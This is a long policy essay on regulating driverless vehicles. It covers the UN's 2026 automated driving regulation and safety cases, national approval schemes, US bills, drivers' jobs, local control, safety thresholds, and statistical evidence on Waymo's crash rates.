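The delay also varies from place to place, even when the technology is the same. By Carp's count, ten states expressly permitted the deployment of fully autonomous vehicles in 2018, while Connecticut, New York, Massachusetts and the District of Columbia still required a licensed driver who could take control. Only a few of the ten had made clear that an automated driving system satisfies traffic laws that mention a driver.

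### When the rules come first

In June 2024 UN officials said that their work on regulating autonomous vehicles was moving ahead while development of the vehicles had slowed. The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024) reports that François Guichard, secretary of the working party on automated vehicles, thought this quite usual for the motor industry. He said that rules for electric vehicles had been ready before the vehicles reached the market, and that a framework for hydrogen vehicles was already in place. Level 4 vehicles did not yet exist "for sale as a mass production product".

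The photograph above the article shows a Waymo minivan carrying passengers through Chandler, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. Guichard was right that the global rules were ahead of the cars people could buy, but they were behind the cars people could ride in. Comparing the rules with sales also favors regulators, because in countries with type approval, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone sells it, rules have to precede lawful sales. High costs and unsolved safety problems had slowed the manufacturers as well, so the law was not the only reason level 4 cars weren't on sale.

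Britain is a better counterexample. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, before there was any product for it to authorise, so the law does not always lag, at least within one country. But British legislators could watch driverless taxis operating in America while they debated, which makes legislating early much easier. The Act also needs detailed regulations before anyone can use it fully, so a country that passes its statute early may still issue permits late.

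### The case for leaving the law alone

Dickinson argues that the law should not hurry, because general law (the long-standing rules on negligence, defective products, contracts and fraud) can already deal with most new machines. He also thinks statutes written for a single technology tend to do harm that outlasts the fear that prompted them.

One of Dickinson's examples is the lift. When early lifts injured people, courts applied their usual test of whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules on ropes, brakes and operators. Many states forbade anyone under eighteen to operate a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute, a slow walking pace. Minnesota required a licensed attendant, though only in cities of more than 50,000 people, and Dickinson suspects that this pleased the lift operators' union.

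He also uses the 1986 hacking statute, which the 2013 notes treat as decades late. Congress aimed it at people who broke into sensitive computer systems, and in 1996 extended it to practically every machine connected to the internet. Because the statute forbids exceeding "authorized access", employers and prosecutors could argue that someone who broke an office computer policy had broken federal law. The Supreme Court did not reject that reading until 2021, in a case about a policeman who had looked up a number plate for private reasons. Congress therefore passed the law some twenty years after the first phone hackers appeared, and it was then too broad for another twenty-five years.

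Dickinson concludes that innovation should be lawful until it demonstrably causes harm, and that courts should then provide the remedy. He accepts that new technology sometimes requires new law, but thinks clarifying how the old law applies is usually enough. The Brookings figures give his view some support, since uncertainty was the most common gap and courts regularly resolve uncertainty.

His default works much better for software than for cars. Carp, writing eight years earlier, observed that when legislators do nothing, existing prohibitions stay in force, along with ambiguous terms and requirements that no longer serve a purpose. A court applying negligence law cannot authorize an empty car in a state whose traffic code requires a driver. A judge might read "driver" to include a computer, but a company would have to risk breaking the law to find out. The company needs a technology-specific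 statute that permits driverless cars, and Google lobbied Nevada for one. Leaving the law alone would have prolonged the delay.

Relying on courts has other drawbacks, since they normally act after somebody has been hurt and, as the hacking case suggests, can take decades to correct a bad reading of the law. Dickinson concedes that fault may be hard to find when a crash traces back to the inscrutable workings of a neural network, though he thinks existing doctrines offer several ways round this. His examples of foolish rules do not discredit sensible ones. He accepts that early lifts posed real risks, and says his main worry is less about unwise safety standards than about industries capturing the process and rules staying in force after the machines they describe are gone. Civil aviation fits his argument poorly, because it has many detailed safety rules specific to aircraft and *Social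 Control of Technological Risks* counts the industry among the great successes of risk management.

His warning is strongest against laws that prescribe how a machine must be built or who must attend it, because engineers may soon find a better way. It is much weaker against a law that removes a particular obstacle, such as one that counts an automated driving system as the driver. Such a law can leave the rules on negligence and defective products unchanged.

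### When waiting is worth it

If the technology is good, delay does harm because people go without its benefits. With autonomous cars, that harm may include deaths. But if the technology is dangerous, or nobody yet knows whether it is, waiting can prevent a mistake that would be hard to undo.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. People learn by using it more widely, which exposes problems, and by waiting, because some effects take years to appear whatever the scale. Wider use cannot be reversed. The company that controls the technology may know more than the regulator, but it is also more eager than society to expand use, because it escapes some of the harm or takes an outsized share of the gains.

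The regulator's best policy in this model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level of deployment it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information, and revises it as evidence comes in. It can leave the company alone below the cap because the company is more eager to expand than the regulator is, so if private information makes even the company hold back, society should be glad that it did. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case. They also prove that, among the policies that do as well, this is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later without being bound to it. Waiting is even more valuable if people use the time to build safeguards or institutions.

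This is theory without data, and much of it depends on the assumption that expansion is irreversible. A company can take its taxis off the road in an afternoon, but it is harder to restore bus routes that a city has closed in the meantime. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars quote Collingridge's dilemma and neglect his remedies, several of which would make expansion easier to reverse and so reduce the benefit of postponing a decision. He advised societies to keep alternatives available, to prefer technologies whose errors are easy to correct, and to build many small units instead of a few very large ones.

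Lawmakers also learn nothing by waiting unless someone is gathering evidence. Britain could learn from what happened on American streets only because some states had not waited. The triangle rule was half a century old when Aurora and Waymo applied, but FMCSA still could not tell how well it worked because the agency had never tested the rule experimentally.

NHTSA's exemption for Zoox limits how fast the company can deploy its vehicles, but the cap stays the same however well they drive.

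## Where may vehicles drive without a human, and on what terms?

A human driver needs a roadworthy car and a licence to drive it. Most countries regulate the car and the driver under separate rules, often through separate authorities. An automated driving system is part of the vehicle but also does the driver's job, so both authorities have a claim to regulate it. Countries have resolved this overlap in different ways, and much of the argument in 2026 was about who should decide rather than how well the cars drive.

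Driverless taxis are still concentrated in China and the United States. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in more than two dozen large cities across the two countries, after the fleets more than doubled in 2025. The London Assembly's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), published in October, reports that nobody had yet launched a fully autonomous passenger service in Europe.

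### What the UN regulation requires

The regulation that the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 covers systems at level 3 and above. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer writes it and the authority examines it.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes what a safety case contains. The manufacturer first defines the limits of the operational design domain. It then identifies what could go wrong within those limits, explains how the design deals with each hazard, and shows that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. For example, the manufacturer might claim that the car will stop for a child who runs out between parked cars. It would support this claim by showing how soon the sensors can detect the child, how quickly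 the software reacts and how hard the car can brake, with test results for each step.

Those results come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator is useful only if it behaves like the real world, so the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible and explain its limitations. The authority can audit the evidence, ask for a demonstration or require more tests.

The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, meaning its own procedures for handling safety from development until after the cars are on the road. Internal and independent auditors check these procedures periodically. A safety case is partly a prediction, so once the cars are in service the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events, report those events to the authorities and revise its list of hazards. Each vehicle carries a recorder that stores data on the system's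 performance and protects that data from tampering. The data must be retrievable in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply whatever an investigator needs to interpret it.

The text contains few tests that a car simply passes or fails. It requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system aim to make an unavoidable crash less severe, but it sets no figure for how often a failure may occur. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the general benchmark is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A draft of the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they determine what such a driver would achieve, and does not presume that any method is better than another.

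This freedom is defensible, because nobody can list every situation a car will meet, and a manufacturer that knows the exact test can tune its car to pass it. But two manufacturers may judge their cars against different hypothetical drivers, and two authorities may disagree about the same safety case.

### One text, two treaties, two dates

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties that day. The 1958 Agreement has 62 parties, including the EU countries, Britain and Japan. More than half of them voted, and they agreed unanimously. Under this treaty, a manufacturer that gets its vehicle approved in one member country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 Agreement does not provide for this. Thirteen parties voted under it, including the United States, Canada and China.

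Mutual recognition works only if a country issues approvals for others to recognise. The United States and Canada do not, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. The 1998 treaty therefore lets them share technical rules without mutual recognition. China approves vehicles before sale, but it has also stayed outside the 1958 treaty. According to the European Commission (2025), a qualified majority of those voting can adopt a rule under the 1958 treaty, whereas the 1998 treaty requires consensus. However, a country has less reason to block a rule under the 1998 treaty, because it does not have to apply the rule once adopted.

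Accepting another country's approval of a safety case, which is a long technical argument, takes more trust than accepting its approval of a headlamp. The session reports for UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that Switzerland asked in January whether an authority receiving another country's approval would need the skills that the regulation demands of approval authorities. Britain's representative answered that only the authority granting the approval would. A country may therefore have to accept an approval based on a safety case that its own officials could not have assessed, and a manufacturer could look for the most lenient authority. The UN guidance should help authorities reach similar answers, but it cannot make them equally strict.

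Reports differed on when the rules would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* forecast that they would enter into force in roughly a month. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association, forecast implementation in late 2026 or early 2027. François Guichard of the UN working party told the news agency AFP that the rules would take effect in January 2027.

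Guichard was right about the 1958 version. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object to what will be Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, on about 30 January 2027. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

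UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms that the committee established the 1998 version in June. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the forum's vote is enough to establish it. Each country then decides through its own procedures whether to adopt some or all of it into national law, and a country that finds it cannot must tell the forum why. In early December 2026, therefore, neither version by itself bound any manufacturer.

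Even after January, a UN approval will settle only whether the vehicle is acceptable. At the same session, the forum amended some 90 older regulations so that they can apply to cars without a steering wheel or pedals. Domestic law still determines where people may use such cars, as it does under the Vienna Convention. A dealer could therefore lawfully sell an approved car in a country that does not let it drive with nobody on board.

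### Approval before sale or certification by the manufacturer

Europe uses type approval, in which an authority tests and approves a vehicle before sale. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies and the regulator checks afterwards. When no rule covers a new technology, European authorities cannot approve it, so it stays off the market. But the United States has no federal standard for how well an automated driving system must drive, so a car with ordinary pedals and mirrors complies whatever its software is like. This explains much of why driverless taxis appeared first in the United States.

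The EU has had a procedure for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, limits the scheme to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. The United States similarly caps the number of exempted vehicles, but its exemption is from equipment standards, while European officials assess the driving system itself. In 2026 the EU added technical specifications for automated valet parking, where a car parks itself after its driver gets out. One reason given was that manufacturers are ready to produce these systems on a large scale.

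A safety case fits type approval well, because an official judges it, but fits self-certification badly. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective, so that the manufacturer and the regulator can run the same test and get the same result. Two people can reach different conclusions from the same safety case, and a manufacturer that certified its own would be judging its own argument. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, though the text may influence what American regulators consider good evidence.

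The alternative is to write objective tests of driving. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was responding to mishaps by developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles drive. Manufacturers could certify compliance with such rules in the usual way, but the rules can cover only the situations that regulators anticipate.

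Type approval can stop a dangerous system before it hurts anyone, but only if the authority understands the system, and the authority learns little about how the cars perform in real traffic before it approves them. Self-certification produces that evidence faster but exposes other road users to risk from the first cars.

### National rules

The countries that have legislated differ most in who decides where the cars run and in what they still ask people to do.

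| Country | Who passes the vehicle | Who decides where it runs | People required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Transport secretary, once the rules are ready | Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, with local consent, for passenger services | A licensed operator, but no driver |
| Germany | Federal motor transport authority | Mostly state authorities | A technical supervisor on call |
| Japan | Transport ministry | Prefectural public safety commission | A supervisor, and someone to attend accidents |
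| China | Industry ministry, through pilot schemes | City authorities | Varies by city |
| United States | The manufacturer | State authorities | Varies by state |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out the most complete scheme. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone on board monitoring it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that runs with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The government must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

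Most of this is not yet in use. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) said in late September that insurers were still waiting for the government's next consultation and that wider deployment was expected from 2027. But since 15 May 2026 companies have been able to apply for automated passenger services permits under Part 5 of the Act, a separate scheme that allows trials without a safety driver.

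London's first robotaxi service did not use the new permit. On 3 September Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in 15 cars, each with a driver. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, says the reason for the drivers is "legal rather than technical". Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which require a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey. At that point no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process.

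A driver must be in the car because of the licence, but that does not show that the cars could drive without one. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) describes the service as a period of safety testing. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, would not estimate when regulators would authorise more than this, but analysts suggested 2027 or even 2028.

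Germany's 2021 law, passed three years before Britain's, allows level 4 vehicles on public roads within approved operating areas. The federal motor transport authority grants a permit for the vehicle, and the authority responsible for the roads, usually a state one, approves the area. Every vehicle also needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. If a parked lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the car must stop safely and propose going round, and the supervisor decides whether it may. The supervisor does not steer and need not watch continuously.

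German law requires the kind of remote assistance that SAE International treats as compatible with level 4. The car still counts as fully autonomous in the sense that nobody stands ready to drive it, except when it needs the supervisor's approval. Five years after the law passed, Europe still had no fully autonomous passenger service, so permission was available to German companies well before they made much use of it.

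Japan has allowed level 4 services since April 2023. The operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which must first ask the local mayor's opinion. The first permit went to the town of Eiheiji, for small electric carts that follow a disused railway route at about 12 km/h. The operator must appoint a supervisor, who has to alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene after an accident. Japan has therefore reassigned to the supervisor the driver's duty to help the injured, which Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention does not assign to anyone.

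China has let its cities make rules for driverless vehicles before setting national ones. Shenzhen's 2022 rules allow fully autonomous vehicles to run without a driver, but only in areas and on roads that the traffic police designate. The central government has since drafted a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that this standard builds on the UN draft and adds further and more detailed provisions, according to the session reports for UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems*. The national standard would set the same minimum vehicle requirements in every city and let China settle some questions the UN negotiators left open, without waiting for other countries to agree.

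In the United States, the federal government regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, and states regulate who drives them and how. That division left each state to decide whether a computer may drive, and states have decided differently. Arizona has allowed cars to drive empty since 2018, California runs its own permit system, and the District of Columbia still allows tests only with a human safety driver at the wheel. States are now writing rules for driverless trucks as well, and Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and litigation as the trucks move from testing to deployment.

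### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would replace some of this variety with national rules. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 covers automated vehicles generally. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it would be the first federal statute devoted to their safety and would require a vehicle standard unlike any earlier one. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) gives September 2027 as the deadline for the federal standards. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would also override state laws on autonomous vehicles and let manufacturers build them without steering wheels.

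The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 began with sponsors from both parties, Republican Bob Latta and Democrat Debbie Dingell. It advanced by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, after Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted against the current draft. The action record in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) shows that a subcommittee held this vote to send the bill to the full House Committee on Energy and Commerce, although Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributed the vote to the full committee. Dingell still expected the parties to agree eventually, but they had not done so by June, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in mid-August.

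The automated-truck part of the BUILD America 250 Act had much wider support. It would allow warning beacons, require a person on board when a truck carries hazardous loads or children, and give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national safety standard. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the standard would require a manufacturer to show through a safety case that its truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. This would bring the UN's method into American law for trucks, and the regulator would have to decide how a safety case can coexist with self-certification.

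The bill would also require a commercial licence for anyone who drives a truck remotely or stands by to take over, and would count time spent monitoring a truck towards the legal limit on driving hours. All these workers, and the dispatchers, would have to be in the United States, which would keep them within reach of American regulators and keep the jobs in the country. A committee representing industry, labour, police, insurers and others would recommend how many trucks one person may look after.

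The bill's effect on state law is less certain. Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking* (2026) says that national performance standards would replace varying state rules, while Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) says only that the bill could override some of them. Holland & Knight reads the bill as confirming that the existing federal power to override state laws on truck safety extends to automated trucks.

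Neither bill was law in early December 2026. Only the House transportation committee had approved BUILD America 250, despite some headlines announcing that the full House had passed it. The bill never reached the House floor, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Congress had extended the existing highway law until 11 December and was likely to extend it again. Leaders of the energy committee had hoped to attach the SELF DRIVE Act to the same highway package, so that bill also lost its most likely route to passage. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027.

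What happens then depends largely on Democrats, who won the House in November. Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026) reports that Rick Larsen, their likely chair of the transportation committee, has said he will not start from scratch. The campaigners behind the petitions object mainly to the money for highways, but Streetsblog USA also objects that the bill would clear the way for "untested" autonomous vehicles. That complaint is odd given that the bill requires a safety case, but it has some merit for the next two years, because driverless trucks are already on the road and the standard would still be unwritten.

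### Drivers' jobs

Some opponents would refuse permission even to a car that drove perfectly, because it would put people out of work. London has more than 120,000 taxi and private hire drivers. Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly's transport committee, wrote that private hire drivers had told the committee they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods". In Washington, unions have resisted the SELF DRIVE Act.

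These objections have already changed policy. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, scaled back a plan to allow robotaxis outside New York City after taxi drivers protested. In the District of Columbia, councilmember Charles Allen wrote concessions into a bill that would let driverless services start by 2028. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* (2026) describes the November version, which would cap autonomous vehicles at 800 across all companies and give ride-hailing drivers, who generally cannot unionise under federal law, a right to organise. At a protest in October, some union officials said they did not oppose the technology but wanted drivers not to be left behind.

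Allen replies to opponents that the cars will become common anyway, so the District should regulate them "on our terms", which Allen says it failed to do when Uber and Lyft arrived. Allen also argues that cars that obey traffic laws and never drive drunk will protect pedestrians.

The drivers have a fair complaint. They stand to lose their income through no fault of their own, while most of the gain goes to companies and passengers. (Passengers save little money for now, as Uber charges about the same for a robotaxi in London as for an ordinary car.) But banning the cars to preserve the jobs takes the service away from everyone who would have used it, and if the cars are safer than human drivers, some people will die in crashes that the cars would have avoided. The harm from a ban grows as the cars improve.

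Measures that slow the change or compensate for it are easier to defend than a ban. A cap of 800 vehicles gives drivers time to retire or find other work, though it also protects the companies that enter first. The right to organise would help drivers bargain with Uber, but not with a robotaxi company that employs no drivers. The District's bill would also extend that right to workers who maintain the autonomous cars. Funding would help drivers more directly. The London Assembly committee wants TfL to seek funding for a fair transition, and BUILD America 250 includes grants to train people to operate and maintain automated trucks. Neither would guarantee a 55-year-old driver an equivalent job, and how much they help will depend mostly on the amount of money provided.

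Concern for domestic workers is also one reason, along with national security, for a bill to ban Chinese connected vehicles and components. Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill* (2026) reports that leaders in both chambers agreed on the bill on 2 December, with a House vote due the following week. The truckers' association OOIDA supports it partly because it fears that hackers could attack autonomous trucks. The ban would apply to Chinese cars regardless of how well they drove. Britain has so far taken a different view, and the Chinese company Baidu is testing its cars in London.

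### Local control

The other main objection is that the wrong level of government is deciding. The British government licenses tests on London's streets, and Transport for London (TfL) has no say. It also issues permits for passenger services, but only if TfL consents. TfL licenses ordinary taxis itself, and the London Assembly committee wants it to have the same power over driverless ones.

The committee's reasons concern problems that a national vehicle test would miss. Hesitant cars could delay buses or block a junction. Fire crews and police need a way to deal with an empty car. The vehicles on trial in London cannot take wheelchairs, and no driver would be there to help older or disabled passengers get in. The committee also doubts that safety results from American cities will hold on London's roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there,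 questioned the companies' safety claims in evidence to the committee.

In the United States the dispute is about whether Congress should override the states. Latta presents national standards as the way to fill gaps in safety (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). Supporters of the truck bill add that other countries are moving faster (Congressman Vince Fong's office, 2026, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*). But Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, expressed "grave concerns" about what he called a broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority in the SELF DRIVE Act.

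Both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different decisions. National or international approval makes sense for the vehicle, since a truck that crosses four states cannot have four designs and few cities could assess a safety case for driving software. But a city knows much more than a national agency about which streets flood, where ambulances need to get through and how many more cars the centre can hold. It can make decisions about those matters without judging the software. The hardest question to assign is whether a system that drives well in Phoenix will also drive well in London, because an operational design domain is partly a list of local conditions. The city can reasonably insist on local evidence even if a national authority evaluates it.

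Local control is also open to abuse. A city can use worries about congestion to protect its taxi trade, and companies will struggle to prove this unless the city says in advance what it will consider. TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide whether to consent, but in October it had still not said when it would publish it.

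## How safe must a machine be before it may operate alone, and how can that be shown?

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and the new UN regulation both measure a driverless car against a careful and competent human driver. A regulator could choose an easier standard or a much harder one, and the same car can pass one and fail another. Showing that a car meets the chosen standard is difficult because serious crashes are rare. In the United States in 2013, people drove about 92 million miles for every death on the road.

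### Five thresholds

The simplest threshold is the average driver. A car meets it by crashing no more often per mile than human-driven cars do on the same roads. The careful and competent driver is a stricter threshold, and a regulator can apply it to a single crash by asking whether such a driver would have avoided the crash.

A third threshold, positive risk balance, requires that replacing human drivers reduce overall harm. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how engineers estimate this in advance. For each kind of situation the car will meet, they multiply how often it arises by the chance of a crash and by how badly a crash would hurt people, then add up the results across the operational design domain. A car that often scrapes bumpers at walking pace but almost never injures anyone could fail a test that counts crashes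 and still pass this one.

The "absence of unreasonable risk" threshold requires the developer to find the hazards and reduce each one to a level that society accepts. The last threshold requires the car to be far safer than human drivers, for example with 75% fewer deaths per mile.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Phil Koopman uses two imaginary fleets to show how a fleet can meet one of these standards and fail another. The first replaces every car in America and cuts road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone it kills is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. The second drives exactly like an average 18-year-old, with quick reactions and poor judgement but no specific fault that an engineer could fix. The table also includes a car only 10% safer than the average driver.

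| Threshold | Fleet that kills only schoolchildren | Fleet of 18-year-olds | Car 10% safer than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Careful and competent driver | Fail | Fail | Probably fail |
| Positive risk balance | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No unreasonable risk | Fail | Pass, on Koopman's reading | Depends on its faults |
| 75% fewer deaths | Pass | Fail | Fail |

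The first fleet passes even the 75% test, so a stricter average does not solve the problem. According to *Data*, a newspaper report on Waymo's driving in Phoenix, the company had an excellent overall record in May 2026, when it stopped driving on freeways so that it could fix how its cars handled construction sites.

The second fleet passes the "no unreasonable risk" test because Koopman is thinking of American recalls, where the regulator must identify a specific defect before it can act. The fleet might well fail the test under European law. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the EU's approval rules and an earlier UN regulation define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline for what is reasonable.

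Koopman treats these standards as separate requirements, all of which a car must meet. It must do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, must not shift substantial risk onto any identifiable group, and must obey traffic rules unless it has a good reason not to. Once a car meets these minimums, he sees no need to wait for further improvement. This is better than a single number, but it needs a rule about evidence, because if a regulator divides the crash data among enough groups, some group will look worse off by chance. The requirement to protect every group could then block a car that shifts no substantial risk onto any of them.

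### How many miles would be enough?

The obvious way to test an autonomous car is to drive it a long way and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated the distance required. They began with the best case, in which the cars kill nobody.

Suppose human driving causes F deaths per mile. A fleet that was exactly as deadly would complete n miles without a death with a probability of (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn). To be confident at level C that a fleet is safer than that, its clean run must be so long that an equally deadly fleet would have managed it with a probability of only 1 − C. Solving for the distance gives:

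n = −ln(1 − C) / F

In 2013, the American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by 0.0000000109). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If the cars kill one person, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths it is nearly 580 million.

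Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. If their death rate were actually 20% lower, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. If it were 5% lower, they would have to drive 215 billion. The calculation also assumes that the human rate is fixed and known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved.

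Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are about seventy times as common. Under the same formula, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, and 161 million miles would usually reveal a 20% improvement. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, nearly always with a trained person at the wheel. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. That is still true of a new company, but one fleet has since driven far enough to answer the question for injuries.

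### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 183 instead of 1,024. It also calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or 3 instead of 58.

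Those 1,024 crashes are an estimate rather than an observed count, and Waymo's researchers produced it in several steps. They started with police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where Waymo operates, and kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways.

Next, they counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits someone else's car has the same rate per vehicle, but comparing it with one crash in 200 miles would make it look twice as dangerous.

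The figure for human drivers includes an estimate of the injury crashes that people never report to the police, which NHTSA puts at about 32% of the total. Including them raises the figure by nearly half. This correction is uncertain because it comes from national data and reporting may differ between cities, but without it Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

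Finally, they weighted the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. They could not adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require it to file. It includes any crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records do not list untouched vehicles either. If driverless cars cause more such crashes than people do, perhaps by stopping unexpectedly and making others swerve, the comparison with human drivers will not show it.

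There is much less evidence on deaths. At the national rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. There has been at least one, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car whose driver fled. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time, so a total of one would prove little. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

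There is indirect evidence, though. It would be very surprising if cars that so rarely cause serious injuries killed people as often as human drivers do. Waymo has also simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these simulations test only how the software handles situations in which people made fatal mistakes, and it may make different ones.

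### Objections to the comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has reached a result similar to Waymo's own. This matters because the most obvious objection to Waymo's result is that the company assessed its own safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes.

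The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but results vary by city. On all police-reportable crashes, IIHS found Waymo 76% better than people in Phoenix, 35% better in San Francisco and 4% worse in Austin, where it had little data. In its own analysis of injury crashes, Waymo found a 90% reduction in San Francisco, one of its best results for any city. The two studies counted different crashes over different years, so both may be right, but the size of the advantage depends on which crashes a study counts. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies do not have to disclose.

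Most of Waymo's competitors do not disclose their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. Its findings point the same way as Waymo's, but the method cannot detect a company whose cars have twice as many crashes of every type per mile, because the mix would be unchanged. A law that made permission depend on a crash rate would therefore have to require companies to report their mileage.

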